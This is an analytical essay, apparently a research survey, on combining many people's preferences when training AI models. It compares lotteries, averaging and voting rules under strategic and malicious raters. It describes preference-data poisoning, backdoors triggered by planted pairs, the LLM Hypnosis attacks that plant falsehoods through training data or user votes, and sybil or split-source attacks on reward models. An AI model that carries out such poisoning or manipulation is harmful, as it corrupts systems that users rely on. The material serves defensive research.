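Majority voting on each question also meets both conditions, so the paper's theorem implies that it is strategyproof here too, although the paper does not single it out. Majority voting involves no chance, except perhaps to break ties, so honest reporting does not require a lottery in this model.

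This is consistent with Hylland's theorem that the random dictatorships are the only unanimous, strategyproof rules. The theorem allows preferences that aren't a sum of separate preferences on each question, and the linear model excludes them. For example, if a source mainly wants two answers to match, its best vote on one question depends on how the other turns out, so it may have a reason to vote against the response it would otherwise prefer.

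Majority voting also limits a malicious minority to reversing close votes, whereas the lottery gives it a chance of deciding every question, including those on which all the honest sources agree.

A close vote can still have high stakes. Suppose five honest sources think one response would be a disaster, while the other four slightly prefer it. A single saboteur can tie the vote at five all. Averaging, unlike majority voting, would account for how strongly the five object.

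#### The price of ignoring strength

Majority voting can even make everyone worse off, as in this example with three people and three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes, strength 5 | no, strength 1 | no, strength 1 |
| Bob | no, strength 1 | yes, strength 5 | no, strength 1 |
| Cat | no, strength 1 | no, strength 1 | yes, strength 5 |

The majority answers no every time. Each person loses the question they care about most and wins two they hardly care about, for a total of (−5 + 1 + 1)/2 = −1.5. Averaging honest reports would answer yes every time, giving each person +1.5. The lottery gives each person −0.5, which is better than majority voting but worse than flipping a coin for each question.

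No other honest rule fully solves this problem. *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018) notes that when a group makes several yes-or-no decisions, any rule that is both strategyproof and Pareto optimal (nobody can gain without someone else losing) is dictatorial. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) traces the conflict to the fact that efficiency before the votes are known requires maximising a weighted sum of utilities. Such a sum counts how strongly people feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

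### Turning the lottery into one model

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the lottery's expected welfare without a visible draw. This follows from the properties of the impact vector. Each person has an ideal impact, and the lottery's expected impact is the average of these, weighted by each person's probability of being drawn. The set of possible impacts is convex, so it contains this average. If the average lies inside the boundary, exactly one weight vector produces it. If it lies on the boundary, a single model can only approach it.

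If seven of ten people want yes on a single question, the compiled model would say yes 70% of the time. With many questions that share a few features, its answers may not match the vote on each one, because the construction only guarantees the average impact. A developer could also compile the results of majority voting into one model, but for the same reason, that model might answer some questions at random even though the vote was decisive. It would then lose some of the protection that majority voting gives on individual questions.

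### Ordinary preference training as a lottery

Some developers may already be running something like the lottery without intending to. In ordinary RLHF, the developer pools everyone's labels and fits one model. At the best fit, no small change to the weights improves the model's predictions, which means that

average of α × (share of labels for the first response − model's probability of giving it) = 0.

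The labels and the model therefore have the same average impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that the fitted model gives everyone the same expected welfare as a system that answers each question by picking a labeller at random and doing what that labeller would choose.

This result holds only if the training questions have the same mix as the questions the system later faces. Pooled training is strategyproof only if the labels are also nearly deterministic, meaning that people almost always pick the response they prefer. If each person's share of the labels is also the same on every question, pooled training is equivalent to a random dictatorship in which each person's chance of being drawn equals that share.

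When labels are noisy, honest reporting is no longer a labeller's best strategy. Someone with a mild preference might honestly choose the first response 60% of the time, which moves the average 10 points away from an even split. If they choose it every time, they move the average 50 points and have five times the influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeller always gains by acting more decisive than they are. The gap between pooled training and the lottery shrinks exponentially as labels become more precise, but it shrinks slowly if people are nearly indifferent on some questions.

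The equivalence also depends on the model answering at random with the fitted probabilities. If the developer then trains the chatbot to give whichever response scores higher, much of the randomness disappears and the result no longer applies.

Pooling is a problem for defenders of averaging too, because it discards the record of who gave each label. With that record, a developer could reweight the labels so that training produces the weighted average of everyone's preferences. If every labeller has to count equally on every question, at most one model can match the labels, ignoring features that no question tests, and changing the mix of questions doesn't help.

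### What the lottery costs in this model

In the worst case, the lottery does no better than flipping coins. Suppose one person wants yes on two questions, with strengths of 10 and 8. Nine others want no on both, each with a strength of 1. The total strength is 10 for yes and 9 for no on the first question, and 8 for yes and 9 for no on the second. Averaging therefore answers yes and then no, for a total welfare of ½ + ½ = 1.

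The lottery picks yes with the same probability p on both questions. Its total welfare is 1 × (p − ½) on the first question and −1 × (p − ½) on the second, which sum to zero. Changing the drawing probabilities can't help, because nobody's favourite pair of answers is yes to the first question and no to the second. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the worst-case loss is unbounded whenever more than one person's welfare counts. However, the best achievable total in this example is small compared with what the first person has at stake.

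The loss is limited when people want similar things. Let θ̄ be the average of everyone's weights, λₙ the probability of drawing person n, and D the largest distance between any two possible impacts. The lottery's loss is then at most

D × (λ₁‖θ₁ − θ̄‖ + … + λₙ‖θₙ − θ̄‖).

Person n likes their own ideal impact at least as much as the one that is best for θ̄, so switching to person n's ideal can lower average welfare only to the extent that θₙ differs from θ̄.

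Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the actual loss by fitting a weight vector to each person's choices in four datasets. The third column gives the lottery's loss as a share of the best achievable gain over flipping coins. The last column shows how often the fitted weights predicted choices left out of the fitting.

| What people were judging | Comparisons per person | Lottery's loss | Correct predictions |
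|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 480 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers (2,387 annotators) | 57 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Where to send donated food (19 people) | 45 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Self-driving car dilemmas | 69 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The losses are far from the worst case and are smallest where majorities are largest. A simple calculation suggests why. If everyone cares equally about a question and the majority leads by a margin m, the lottery achieves a share m of the possible gain, while majority voting would achieve all of it. The need for honest reporting therefore does not fully account for these losses, because another strategyproof rule might avoid much of them.

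The figure for self-driving cars may be too high. The fitted weights predicted those choices so poorly that their probability forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Errors in fitting can look like disagreement between people, which would inflate the lottery's apparent loss. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) used 137 weight vectors from the same website and found an average angle of only 21 degrees between them, which suggests much more agreement.

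The benchmark also relies on a questionable common scale for the strength of people's preferences. The model estimates strength from how consistently people choose, so a careful labeller counts as caring more than a careless one.

The assumption of linear preferences held up better. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data, where using the simpler model lost about 1% of the achievable welfare. On the other datasets, it lost at most 4%.

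In these data, when people choose consistently, welfare also varies less from person to person under the lottery than under averaging or pooled training. But all three methods left some of the annotators of chatbot answers worse off than flipping coins would have.

### Proportional influence without a draw

Someone who favors the lottery because it gives minorities their share of influence can get a similar result without chance. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which picks the weight vector with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the sources' vectors. With two groups, this vector divides the angle between theirs in proportion to group size. If a 30% minority's vector is at 90 degrees to the majority's, the angular mean is 27 degrees from the majority's, and the minority wins 30% of the disputed cases, compared with 25.8% under ordinary averaging.

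Baharav and colleagues prove that, with any number of groups, each group agrees with the result on at least its proportional share of comparisons. Like the model from Feffer and colleagues, the proof assumes that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. On the original kidney, food and self-driving car data, the choice of rule hardly mattered because people's vectors were so similar. It mattered more when the researchers kept only the two most divisive features in each dataset. In the kidney data, the worst-served person then got 0.3 times their proportional share under averaging and 3.3 times under the angular mean.

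The angular mean isn't strategyproof. If the 30% minority reports a vector at 150 degrees to the majority instead of 90, the result moves to 45 degrees, and the minority wins half the disputed cases.

It protects against malice better than the lottery but less well than averaging. The proof shows that the result is never more than (1 − a) × 180 degrees from the vector of a group with share a. If the honest sources all agree and hold 90% of the weight, saboteurs can turn the result by at most 18 degrees. A turn that large reverses a tenth of comparisons, as many as under the lottery, but only those that the honest sources consider fairly close. On the scale used earlier, honest welfare falls from 1 to about 0.976, compared with 0.997 under averaging and 0.90 under the lottery.

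### Floors on harm

Averaging can leave some people much worse off than others, so Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider maximising average welfare subject to a minimum for each person. They prove that the solution is still a weighted average, but with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below that minimum. When they applied this to the annotators of chatbot answers, nobody fell below the minimum, and average welfare dropped as the minimum rose. Most of the drop came from a small number of people for whom the minimum affected the result.

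A saboteur could exploit this protection by claiming to be one of those people. Suppose the floor is 0, so that nobody may be worse off than with coin flips, and the saboteur reports the opposite of the honest sources' average preferences. The system can then keep the saboteur's reported welfare at 0 or above only by keeping average honest welfare at 0 or below. Each honest source also has a floor of 0, so they all end up with exactly 0. If 99 sources want yes on the only question and one saboteur says no, the system has to flip a coin. One source in a million could do this, because the saboteur's weight makes no difference.

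Lower floors are not much safer. In one experiment, Wojtowicz and colleagues capped each person's loss at 5% of their largest possible gain. With that floor, the same false report would limit the honest sources' average welfare to 5% of the best achievable. If the floor is instead a fixed negative number, the saboteur can multiply all its reported weights by a thousand, so that even a tiny gain for the honest sources appears to push the saboteur below the floor.

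One of the floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest does limit the damage a saboteur can do, by guaranteeing each person at least the welfare they would get from the lottery. The saboteur can still block any improvement for the honest sources as a whole, as it can in bargaining with the lottery as the fallback.

Another version accounts for public spirit by requiring people to accept a personal loss if others gain enough. If the rule gives the average more weight than the individual, a tiny saboteur that reports the exact opposite of everyone else's preferences can't block a change that benefits the others. But it could still block the change by exaggerating the strength of its preferences, so this version also needs a cap on scores.

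#### Telling real harm from false claims

Researchers in distributed learning face a similar problem when they give extra weight to participants whose data the shared model fits badly. *FairMean* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) points out that the model also fits participants with corrupted labels badly, so the extra weight amplifies the corruption. Its method caps this weight. In an image-recognition experiment with ten participants, two of them with randomly corrupted labels, accuracy for the worst-served honest participant was 52.0% with the cap, 46.3% under a method that adds weight without a cap, and 37.6% with no extra weight.

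A cap on the extra weight would also limit the influence that sources could gain from false claims under harm floors. If no source's weight could more than double, saboteurs with a tenth of the weight could hold at most about 18% of the new total. But the floor would no longer be guaranteed, because some people with real complaints might need more weight than the cap allows.

The alternative to a lottery is to check what participants report. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of a participant's update can't distinguish someone the model serves badly from someone who inflated the update. The method therefore compares updates with a small set of trusted, correctly labelled examples. In the main image-recognition test, this kept accuracy at about 74% under the most damaging of seven attacks, compared with 44% for the best rival method. This check is possible because pictures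 have correct labels. A designer combining people's values would need other evidence that a complaint is sincere, since a person with unusual values and a saboteur could submit the same report.

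## Evidence from training AI on many people's preferences

Companies that use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually pool everyone's comparisons before fitting a reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that, with enough comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

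Pooled training therefore differs slightly from weighted averaging, because Borda counts use only rankings. In the ten-source example, an option gets 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third. The nine honest sources give P 19 points, C 18 and Q 17, so P wins, although averaging would pick C. If the tenth source is a saboteur that ranks the options Q, Z, C, P, its vote raises Q to 20 points. Q then wins, and honest welfare falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

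Training can then magnify a small change in the scores. In the standard set-up, training multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e^(βg), where g is the better answer's score minus the worse one's and β measures how hard the company optimises. If β is 50 and sabotage changes g from 0.05 to −0.05, training multiplies those odds by about 1/12 instead of about 12.

### One labeller who overstates

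Kleine Buening and colleagues model k labellers, each of whom judges n pairs of answers chosen by someone else. As in the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a labeller's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and labellers choose more consistently when the gap in reward is larger. The weight vector has length at most B. A strategic labeller judges pairs as if it had a different weight vector. The designer wants the highest average reward.

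Even with only two labellers, one can gain by lying. Suppose the first labeller cares only about one feature and the second only about another, both with weight 1. Answer a has half a unit of each feature, while answer b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. With honest reports, a has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as it likes the first, a's reported total drops to 0.5 and b is chosen, which gives the liar 0.75 instead of 0.5. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller, because the liar appears to be very badly off under a.

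In another of the paper's examples, lying does much more damage. Suppose nine labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1/9 each, and a tenth cares only about rhyme, with a weight of 1. Answer a has almost one unit of accuracy. Answer b has 0.01 units of rhyme and almost one unit of a third feature, say capital letters, that nobody cares about. If everyone answers honestly, a wins with a total of about 1, against 0.01 for b. But if the tenth labeller pretends to care only about capital letters, with a weight of 1, the reported totals almost tie, and b wins because it has very slightly more units of capital letters than a has of accuracy. The lie gains the tenth labeller 0.01 and reduces the group's true total from about 1 to 0.01.

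The lie works against Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises total estimated reward and is cautious where its estimates are uncertain. Caution doesn't help, because the lie succeeds even with unlimited data.

The example depends on the nine honest labellers using only a ninth of the range the rules allow, so that one liar at full strength counts as much as all nine together. If the designer rescaled everyone to full strength, the honest total for a would be about 9, and a would win. I therefore read the example more as a warning about capping scores without rescaling them than as evidence against averaging in general. The lottery would pick b only when it drew the liar, and would keep about 90% of the best total on average.

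### How much strategyproof training must lose

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that every strategyproof RLHF method has a welfare ratio of at most 1/k, where k is the number of labellers. With 100 labellers, the ratio would be at most 1%.

If rewards can't be negative, a lottery that draws each of k labellers with probability 1/k achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the best option's total reward. The labeller drawn gets their highest available reward, and the others get at least 0. The expected total is therefore at least 1/k times the sum of everyone's highest rewards, and no single option can be worth more than that sum. This holds even if the labellers' rewards aren't on a common scale, but it can fail if rewards can be negative. For example, if two labellers each get 1 from their own favourite, −10 from the other's and 0.9 from a compromise, the lottery gives each of them −4.5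 on average.

If the ceiling is correct, no strategyproof method has a better guarantee than the lottery when we know only the number of labellers, k. For deterministic methods, the proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which rules out nearly all strategyproof methods except a fixed dictator. The dictator's favourite may be worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to anyone else, even when another option is worth nearly 1 to all k labellers.

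The proof is also meant to cover methods that use chance. In its example, each of k labellers has a different favourite worth 1, and they all share a second choice worth almost 1, taken from a long list of K candidates. Any strategyproof rule is then assumed to be a mixture of dictatorships and duple rules, which choose between two fixed options. A dictatorship never picks the shared second choice. Because each duple rule can pick only two options, together they pick at least one candidate on the list with probability 2/K or less. When that candidate is the shared second choice, the expected total is close to 1, although always choosing it would give almost k.

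This step has a gap, because Gibbard's theorem also allows unilateral rules that don't always pick the voter's favourite, such as drawing a labeller at random and flipping a coin between their top two options. In this example, that rule picks the shared second choice half the time, which gives more than half of the maximum welfare.

A harder example closes the gap for rules that use only rankings. Suppose each of ten labellers likes 99 private options very slightly more than one option that they all share. By the same reasoning as for long menus, a strategyproof rule that consults one labeller picks the shared option at most 1% of the time, and a vote between two random options picks it even less often. With these 991 options, no strategyproof ranking-based rule can achieve more than about 11% of the best possible welfare, and this limit falls towards 1/k, here 10%, as the private lists get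 longer.

Some strategyproof rules also use the strength of people's preferences. By Hylland's theorem, any such rule that is unanimous must be a random dictatorship, so the ceiling applies to it too. Whether the ceiling applies to the rest seems to be an open question, because there is still no full account of the strategyproof rules that use preference strength.

This is consistent with the much better ratios for three options, where the lottery guarantees half of the best welfare however many people take part. The ceiling depends on having more options than labellers. A hundred labellers can't all have different favourites among three options, so the drawn labeller's choice will usually suit many others. Having more options than labellers is realistic for a chatbot, which has a practically unlimited number of possible answers. But the proof also assumes that each option has its own separate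 feature, so knowing that someone likes one answer doesn't help predict whether they will like another. Real answers share features, so better methods may be possible.

### A median of learned rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose one such method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the weight vector that makes a labeller's choices most probable.) The designer:

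1. estimates a separate weight vector for each labeller
2. marks out a region around each estimate that very probably contains the vector behind the labeller's choices
3. finds the coordinate-wise median for every combination of vectors from those regions
4. picks the policy whose worst reward under any of these medians is highest.

The method works only if the designer can set the average amount of each feature independently. The best policy then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. With perfect estimates, this amounts to a majority vote on whether each feature is good or bad, so the method resists lying and sabotage as well as majority voting on separate questions does.

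This independence is a strong assumption. A chatbot can't be as thorough as possible and as brief as possible at the same time.

With limited data, an estimate can have the wrong sign, and a labeller might then gain a little by compensating for the error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the possible gain is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and κ is larger when the labeller's pairs provide less information about the policies on offer. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons.

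The bound on lost welfare has two parts. As the number of labellers k increases, one part shrinks like √(d/k) and the other grows like k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons from each labeller. Doubling the number of labellers therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second part from growing.

The first part also relies on a doubtful step. The proof assumes that the labellers' weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, and concludes that their median approaches their mean. But the two can remain different however many labellers there are. For example, if 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +5, the mean is +1.4 and the median is −1. The method would then reduce the feature even though increasing it would raise average reward. To show that the method converges to the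 best policy, the proof needs a further condition, such as weights spread symmetrically around their mean.

### Flipped labels and planted feedback

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives a real example of hostile feedback, a chat log in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. We can't tell from one log how common such feedback is, and most of the evidence comes from researchers who attack their own training data.

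The attacks differ in what the attacker can change. In a label-flip attack, the attacker reverses some of the existing choices but can't add or rewrite answers. Other attackers add their own comparisons, and the most powerful can alter both the answers and the choices. A strategic rater controls only their own choices.

*SAFER* (2025) reports earlier findings that flipping just 0.3% of labels can manipulate a model, and that planting 0.5% poisoned pairs can create a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only after some trigger. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), however, cites a theoretical result that misleading a model with added comparisons may take a large number of them. These findings can both be true if implanting one narrow behaviour is much easier than changing how a model behaves in general.

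Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested narrow attacks. They first placed 200 poisoned examples in a training set of 2,000. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. They then showed that a user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers can also cause lasting changes, with hundreds of interactions.

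These results are consistent with the guarantee for capped averaging, under which the honest sources lose at most 0.111 when adversaries hold a tenth of the weight, because that guarantee assumes that every source scores every option. One of the planted falsehoods concerned an imaginary animal that no other user had asked about. The attacker supplied all the feedback on that subject, so the adversarial share that mattered was close to 100%. Hillel and colleagues also cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, a designer can't rely on a large pool of honest raters to dilute an attack on a subject they never rate.

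#### What trimming recovers

Larger attacks on existing labels allow a clearer test of defences. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) flipped the labels on 30% of 160,000 comparisons. They trained on the comparisons with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. Their main model was simple and scored answers from fixed numerical summaries of the text, so the results may not carry over to full chatbots.

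In such a model, flipping a comparison shifts the training signal by a fixed amount, which is larger when the two answers differ more. The designer can therefore calculate how much damage each flip could do, even without knowing which comparisons the attacker flipped. The defence discards the K most influential comparisons, where K is the largest number of flips the designer expects. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. The table shows how far the resulting model is from one trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference.

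| Which 30% the attacker flips | No trimming | Soft trimming | Full trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most influential comparisons | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
| Comparisons chosen to steer the model towards a target | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.118 |

Full trimming removes 88% of the damage in the first row, but there the attacker flips the very comparisons that the defence discards. In the second row it removes only 9%. (All three methods in that row also include a penalty for moving far from the starting model.)

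Across three datasets, versions of trimming with the penalty beat ordinary training when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, the lost data and the penalty could do more harm than the attack itself. As with the trimmed mean, the designer has to guess the size of the attack, losing the guarantee if the guess is too low and good data if it is too high.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to find the bad labels. It gives each label its own error term and penalises these terms, so that only a few labels are marked as outliers. The method made reward models more robust in tests on robot control and text generation. But the proof that it finds the true reward requires the number of bad labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so it does not apply if saboteurs always supply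 a tenth of the labels.

#### Filtering out unreliable raters

A company that removes bad raters instead of bad labels can change whose values count, even when no rater is hostile. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters who judge harm less consistently also tend to rate content as less harmful. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It is still unknown whether the resulting reward models are any better.

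Honest users also give distorted feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving commercial chatbots, reports that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom reward a useful clarifying question. After one experiment failed, the developers stopped training directly on models that predict these votes and used those models only to help rank candidate answers. A filter for unusual feedback would miss this kind of error because most users make it.

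### Drawing a panel of raters

Some recent proposals use chance to decide whose preferences shape the model. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) borrows the method used to select citizens' assemblies. Its Hard Panel approach draws a panel of 145 raters that matches the US population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion, and trains only on that panel's choices. Its Soft Panel approach keeps everyone's data and weights each rater by their chance of being on such a panel.

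With a panel of one, the Hard Panel would be random dictatorship and the Soft Panel would be a form of averaging. The two have the same expected training error for any fixed model, but they can produce different trained models. The Soft Panel trains a compromise model on everyone's weighted choices, while the Hard Panel trains a model that reflects the one panel drawn.

Sana and colleagues trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested how well they followed 75 principles from a separate representative US panel. The Hard Panel came first under all six ways of combining the results, and the Soft Panel beat ordinary unweighted training. The gaps grew with model size. But the main experiments used a single draw of the Hard Panel, so its lead over the Soft Panel may be partly luck.

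A representative panel does not protect against sabotage on its own. If a tenth of the raters were malicious and as likely to be drawn as anyone else, a panel of 145 would usually be between 5% and 15% malicious. Drawing a panel instead of a single rater removes most of random dictatorship's risk of giving control to one bad source, but the designer then averages the panel's preferences, with roughly the same adversarial share as before.

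### A lottery over learned rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, come closer to a lottery over objectives. They learn a small set of weighted reward functions that together reproduce the raters' disagreements. If 70% of raters prefer one answer to another, reward functions with about 70% of the total weight should score it higher. The developer trains one model for each function. One suggested use is to pick a model at random, in proportion to its weight, and return its answer.

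They also show how to prune extreme functions. Suppose the honest raters all agree, and a tenth of all raters are saboteurs who reverse every choice. The honest reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen rater 10% of the time, and the saboteurs' function disagrees 90% of the time. If the set reproduces the raters' choices perfectly, functions that disagree more than eight times as often as the best possible one can hold at most a seventh of the weight. Removing these functions eliminates the saboteurs' function and leaves most of the set intact. It would also eliminate the function of a sincere minority whose choices matched the saboteurs', and it works less well when honest raters disagree, because the saboteurs then stand out less.

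A lottery of this kind may not match what the raters want, because anonymous comparisons don't reveal anyone's favourite. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly. Every comparison also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the raters in the second. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of ambiguity to show that no method can run random dictatorship from anonymous comparisons alone. The equivalence between pooled training and drawing a random labeller avoids the problem because each question there has only two answers. A company that wants to use the lottery with more than two answers has to record who made each choice.

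#### Limits on a group's influence

Kim and colleagues seek roughly proportional influence without needing to identify raters. For each option, they find the lowest share of raters who prefer it in any one-on-one vote. This share limits how many raters can have that option as their favourite. If only 40% prefer C to P, for example, at most 40% can have C as their favourite. Their method picks each option with probability proportional to this limit.

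In the ten-source example, the nine honest sources give P a worst result of 5/9, C and Q 4/9 each, and Z 0. Without the saboteur, the method picks P with probability 5/13 and C and Q with probability 4/13 each, and expected honest welfare is 0.63, compared with 0.556 under the lottery. The saboteur does most harm by ranking the options Z, Q, P, C. Z then wins 6.7% of the time and honest welfare is 0.58. Under the lottery, Z wins 10% of the time and honest welfare is 0.50. The method does better in this case because it can pick C, which no source ranks first.

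The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting. If a group has a share w of the raters and its favourite's worst result is u, it can't raise that favourite's probability above

u/(u + 1 − w),

which is never more than (1 + w)/2. For the saboteur, u and w are both 0.1, so the limit is 10%. A group of a tenth could get its favourite chosen about half the time only if nearly everyone else also preferred that option to each alternative, in which case it would be a popular compromise and do little harm.

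This limit applies to the probability of the group's favourite, which a group can raise without benefiting. If all five P-supporters falsely rank C below Q, P's probability rises from 38% to 56%, but Q's also rises, and the P-supporters' expected score falls from 0.66 to 0.60.

Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to measure how much, on average, a group could raise its favourite film's probability by lying. The gain was 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a policy that no rival policy would beat in a vote. It was 0.09 points under a version of their method that slightly favours popular films.

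The protection makes the results less popular. Raters preferred the film that RLHF chose to a random one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the fully proportional version. When Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on invented preferences about colours, the trained model was preferred to the untrained one 86% of the time with direct preference optimisation and 62% with the proportional method.

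The film test comes closest to comparing a lottery with an average under dishonest reporting, but it included neither rule in its pure form. It used standard RLHF in place of averaging, although RLHF counts rankings rather than scores, and the groups lied to promote a favourite rather than to do harm. No published experiment seems to train models under both a lottery over objectives and capped averaging, expose them to the same malicious raters, and compare the outcomes for the honest raters.

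## Attacks on who is counted, what is offered and how the draw is made

The guarantees so far assume that the malicious sources hold a fixed share ε of the weight, that someone trustworthy wrote the menu, and that the lottery's draw is fair. An adversary may find it easier to break one of these assumptions than to work out the most damaging report.

### Extra sources

Suppose the saboteur in the ten-source example can register under several names, and the designer gives every name equal weight. Each extra name raises the saboteur's chance of being drawn in the lottery, but extra names change the result of capped averaging only when there are enough of them to close the gap between two options.

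| Saboteur's names | Lottery: chance of Z | Lottery: honest welfare | Capped averaging: winner | Capped averaging: honest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.50 | C | 0.80 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.45 | P | 0.60 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.42 | Q | 0.50 |
| 7 | 44% | 0.31 | Q | 0.50 |
| 8 | 47% | 0.29 | Z | 0 |

The second name does more damage under averaging, because C leads P by only 1.8 points. Averaging still gives the honest sources a better result until the eighth name, when Z's 8 points exceed C's 7.2.

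Sources with ordinary aims also have a reason to register twice. Strategyproofness covers only what a source reports, so it does not remove this incentive. Under the lottery, a second ballot raises a P-supporter's own expected score from 0.54 to 0.58.

A rule is false-name-proof if no source can gain by casting extra votes. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer identified all the rules that have this property, treat all options alike and never reward a voter for abstaining. Each time it is used, such a rule can only pick an option at random, or draw two at random and choose the one that every voter prefers, flipping a coin if the voters disagree. In the ten-source example, the honest sources disagree about every pair without Z, and the saboteur can prevent unanimity on the pairs with Z. Each option then wins a quarter of the time, and honest welfare is 0.475. This is worse than the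 lottery if the saboteur has one name, but better if it has two or more.

The result is better if extra names cost something. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) studies votes between two options, where a voter's favourite is worth 1 to them, the other option is worth 0, and each vote after the first costs c. Its best rule gives the leading option a probability of ½ plus c for each vote of its lead, up to 1, so an extra vote never gains a voter more than it costs. If c is 0.15, an option that leads by 3 votes to 2 wins 65% of the time, and one that leads by four votes is certain to win. Close results are rare in a large population, so the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

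Groups can defeat this rule by splitting the cost of one fake vote that benefits all their members. The best rule that resists groups depends much less on the votes. If c is 0.1 and a large population divides two to one, it gives the majority's option only about a 57% chance.

The lottery already has some protection of this kind. In a pool of N ballots, one more ballot raises its owner's share by less than 1/N, so a fake name isn't worth buying if it costs more than 1/N of what the owner stands to gain. A large honest pool therefore discourages strategic sources, but not a saboteur who will buy fake names whatever they cost.

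#### A real lottery over who decides

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has had to consider this attack. Every year it draws ten volunteers at random to form the committee that nominates its leaders. Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, calculated that against 300 legitimate volunteers, an attacker would need 365 of its own for an even chance of taking six seats. An attacker with a tenth of the pool would succeed less than once in 6,000 draws, but would win one time in ten if the committee had a single seat.

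The IETF also allows at most two members from any one organisation, so three conspiring organisations would have to win all six seats open to them. Duke estimates that they would need 771 volunteers to do so. The limit only works if volunteers are truthful about their employers, which the IETF does not routinely check. Remote attendance has made it easier to produce volunteers. Qualifying once took three trips, but someone can now qualify by logging in to three meetings over at least eight months, perhaps under several identities. Duke expects a sudden surge of unfamiliar names to reveal such an attack.

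In July 2026, five of the first 13 names drawn from a pool of 168 were from Huawei, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026). The chair skipped three of them to respect the per-company limit. Without it, Huawei would have held four of the ten seats. A company with many volunteers can get a result like this without any plot.

A designer could limit each supplier of reward models in the same way. If the hostile supplier that provided six of a company's ten models were limited to two, it would hold two of the remaining six, too few to overturn a unanimous choice by the honest models under capped averaging.

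### Splitting one theory into many

Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in ethical egoism, the view that people ought to pursue only their own interests. This person divides the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, so each version gets 9%, less than egoism's 10%. Someone who follows the theory they believe most must therefore act as an egoist, despite being 90% sure that egoism is wrong.

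The split changes nothing under the lottery or averaging, because the ten versions still share the original 90%. A rule that picks the option most likely to be permissible is also unaffected if all ten versions recommend the same act. But if each version recommends a different charity, the egoist's option has a 10% chance of being permissible and each charity has 9%, so egoism wins again. Averaging avoids this as long as the versions score one another's charities highly.

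If a designer instead gives every theory or model equal weight, splitting a source into several versions increases its total weight under both the lottery and averaging. One utilitarian source against one egoist source has half the weight, but ten versions of it would have ten elevenths. A supplier of reward models could exploit this by submitting ten slightly retrained copies. The designer could look for models with nearly identical scores, but independent models that agree would look much the same.

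### Adding and removing options

Whoever writes the menu can attack capped averaging by exploiting how it rescales scores. Suppose nine honest sources and one malicious source choose between A and B. The honest sources score A at 1 and B at 0, the malicious source does the reverse, and A wins with an average of 0.90 to B's 0.10. The adversary then adds K, an option so terrible that the difference between A and B is tiny by comparison. After rescaling, the honest sources score A at 1, B at 0.98 and K at 0. The malicious source scores B at 1 and the others at 0, so B wins by 0.982 to 0.90.

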